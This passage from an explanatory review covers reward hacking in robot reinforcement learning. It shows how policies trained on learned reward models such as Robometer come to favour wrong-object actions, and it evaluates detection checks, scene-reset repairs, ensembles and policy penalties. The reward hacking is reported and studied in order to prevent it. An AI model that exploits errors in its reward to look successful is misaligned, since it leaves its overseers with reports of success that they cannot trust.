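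The check flags Robometer on the drawer task because wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. It also flags Robometer on the real arm's videos, where the averages were 0.59 and 0.10.

Deciding which attempts compete takes more thought on the second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lay nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and not by its colour. A stack with the decoy therefore replaced a stack with the target, and the two had to be compared with each other. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. Before training, the researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements:

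| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, decoy nearly the same red | More | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, decoy nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy nearly the same red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the third arrangement, Robometer gave very low scores to stacks with the blue cube. The policy chose by position, so learning to avoid the blue decoy also taught it to avoid the red one. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two would have raised a false alarm.

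The check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It also ranked risks better than AUROC. Across drawer runs with the frozen policy, the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

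However, the check can't flag a kind of failure that nobody thought to label, such as scratching the cabinet, or behaviour that the initial policy never shows.

### Putting the other drawers back

The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program recreates the scene at each of the eight frames that Robometer sees, but puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. The robot and the named object stay where they were in that frame. The program then renders new images for Robometer to score. If an attempt opened only the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in front of the drawers as they were at the start, with the middle one closed and the upper one partly open.

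The average score of wrong-object failures among the initial policy's attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the results with the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the ordinary Robometer policies.

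Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back didn't help. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts, because the initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It also hides side effects. A robot that opens the right drawer and knocks over a vase would get the same score as one that opens the drawer without touching the vase, because the vase is upright again in the new images. If an unnamed box has to move before the drawer can open, putting it back would produce an image of a physically impossible scene. For reward models in general, Luo and colleagues recommend adding training videos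 in which the robot performs the correct action on the wrong object.

### New failures and human judges

Robot experiments give good support for training a classifier on failures that policies produce. VICE does this automatically by treating every state the policy visits as a negative, and *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, offers it as an alternative to hand-picked examples. Luo and colleagues tested a labelled version, a simple classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts, three quarters of them from policies in earlier training experiments. Training the second study's initial policy with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and didn't increase wrong-object failures. Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's was no better than using the classifier alone. But the classifier works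 for only one task, and its labels came from the simulator.

*PAKT* (2026) instead collects near-misses before training, such as a memory module in the wrong slot or not fully inserted. Its classifiers learn from about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images per task and then stay fixed. This should reduce false positives close to the goal, but the designer has to guess which near-misses the policy will find.

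Human judgements work better when people give them throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Singh and colleagues' robot also did better when it asked questions during practice. Neither approach corrects a mistake that the judges share, as with the hovering hand.

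### Ensembles and cautious scores

If reward models' errors in unfamiliar situations are partly random, separately trained models should disagree there. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores for language models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models score an attempt in which the gripper blocks the camera at 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and all five score an ordinary failure at 0.1. Using the average, blocking the camera gets a reward of 0.3, more than the ordinary failure, but using the lowest score, both get 0.1. However, with the lowest score, a single model that wrongly gives a real success a low score can remove most of its reward.

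*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that, in a small grid world, an ensemble of five reward models lowered the spurious peaks in the learned reward. New policies trained on the finished reward then did at least as well as the policies that had trained alongside it. In robotics, the goal-proximity method described earlier also uses five networks and penalises disagreement among them.

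An ensemble of reward models doesn't help when all its members make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but didn't eliminate it, because their members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The drawer task suggests that robot reward models have the same problem. Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, and RoboReward gave them 0.95. Both models build on Qwen3-VL, and taking the lower of their scores would probably not have prevented the error.

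### Staying near the initial policy

Keeping the policy close to where it started limits how much it can exploit errors in the learned reward. But small changes to each action can add up to a very different outcome. A robot that tilts a cup slightly too far at every step, for example, will end up spilling it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that, in five test environments, penalizing changes in the situations the policy visits worked consistently better than penalizing changes in its actions. A chi-squared penalty also often did better than KL divergence because it grows much faster when rare behaviour becomes common. If a situation becomes 100 times as common, each visit adds about 4.6 to the KL penalty and 99 to the chi-squared penalty.

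Neither penalty is large for behaviour that was common from the start. Wrong-object failures on the drawer task became only 1.8 times as common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, not the direction of the change. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained on Robometer and on the simulator's measure ended up about equally far from the initial policy. Stopping early didn't separate good changes from bad ones either. In the second study, a quarter of the training added 1.1 points of success and 0.7 points of wrong-object failures, and the full training added 8.4 and 3.8.

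More conservative training on recorded data may backfire by increasing reward hacking when a model later learns from new attempts. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found this effect in experiments with language models. Nobody has shown it for robots, but many robot policies go through the same two stages.

The penalty also weakens if the reference policy moves, as it does when training proceeds in rounds and each round penalises only departures from the previous round's policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the exponential weights from each round multiply if the reward is fixed and every round is fully optimised. Ten rounds at a temperature of 0.5 then have the same effect as one round at 0.05, the setting at which wrong-object failures made up 99 percent of all attempts in the example with rare high scores.
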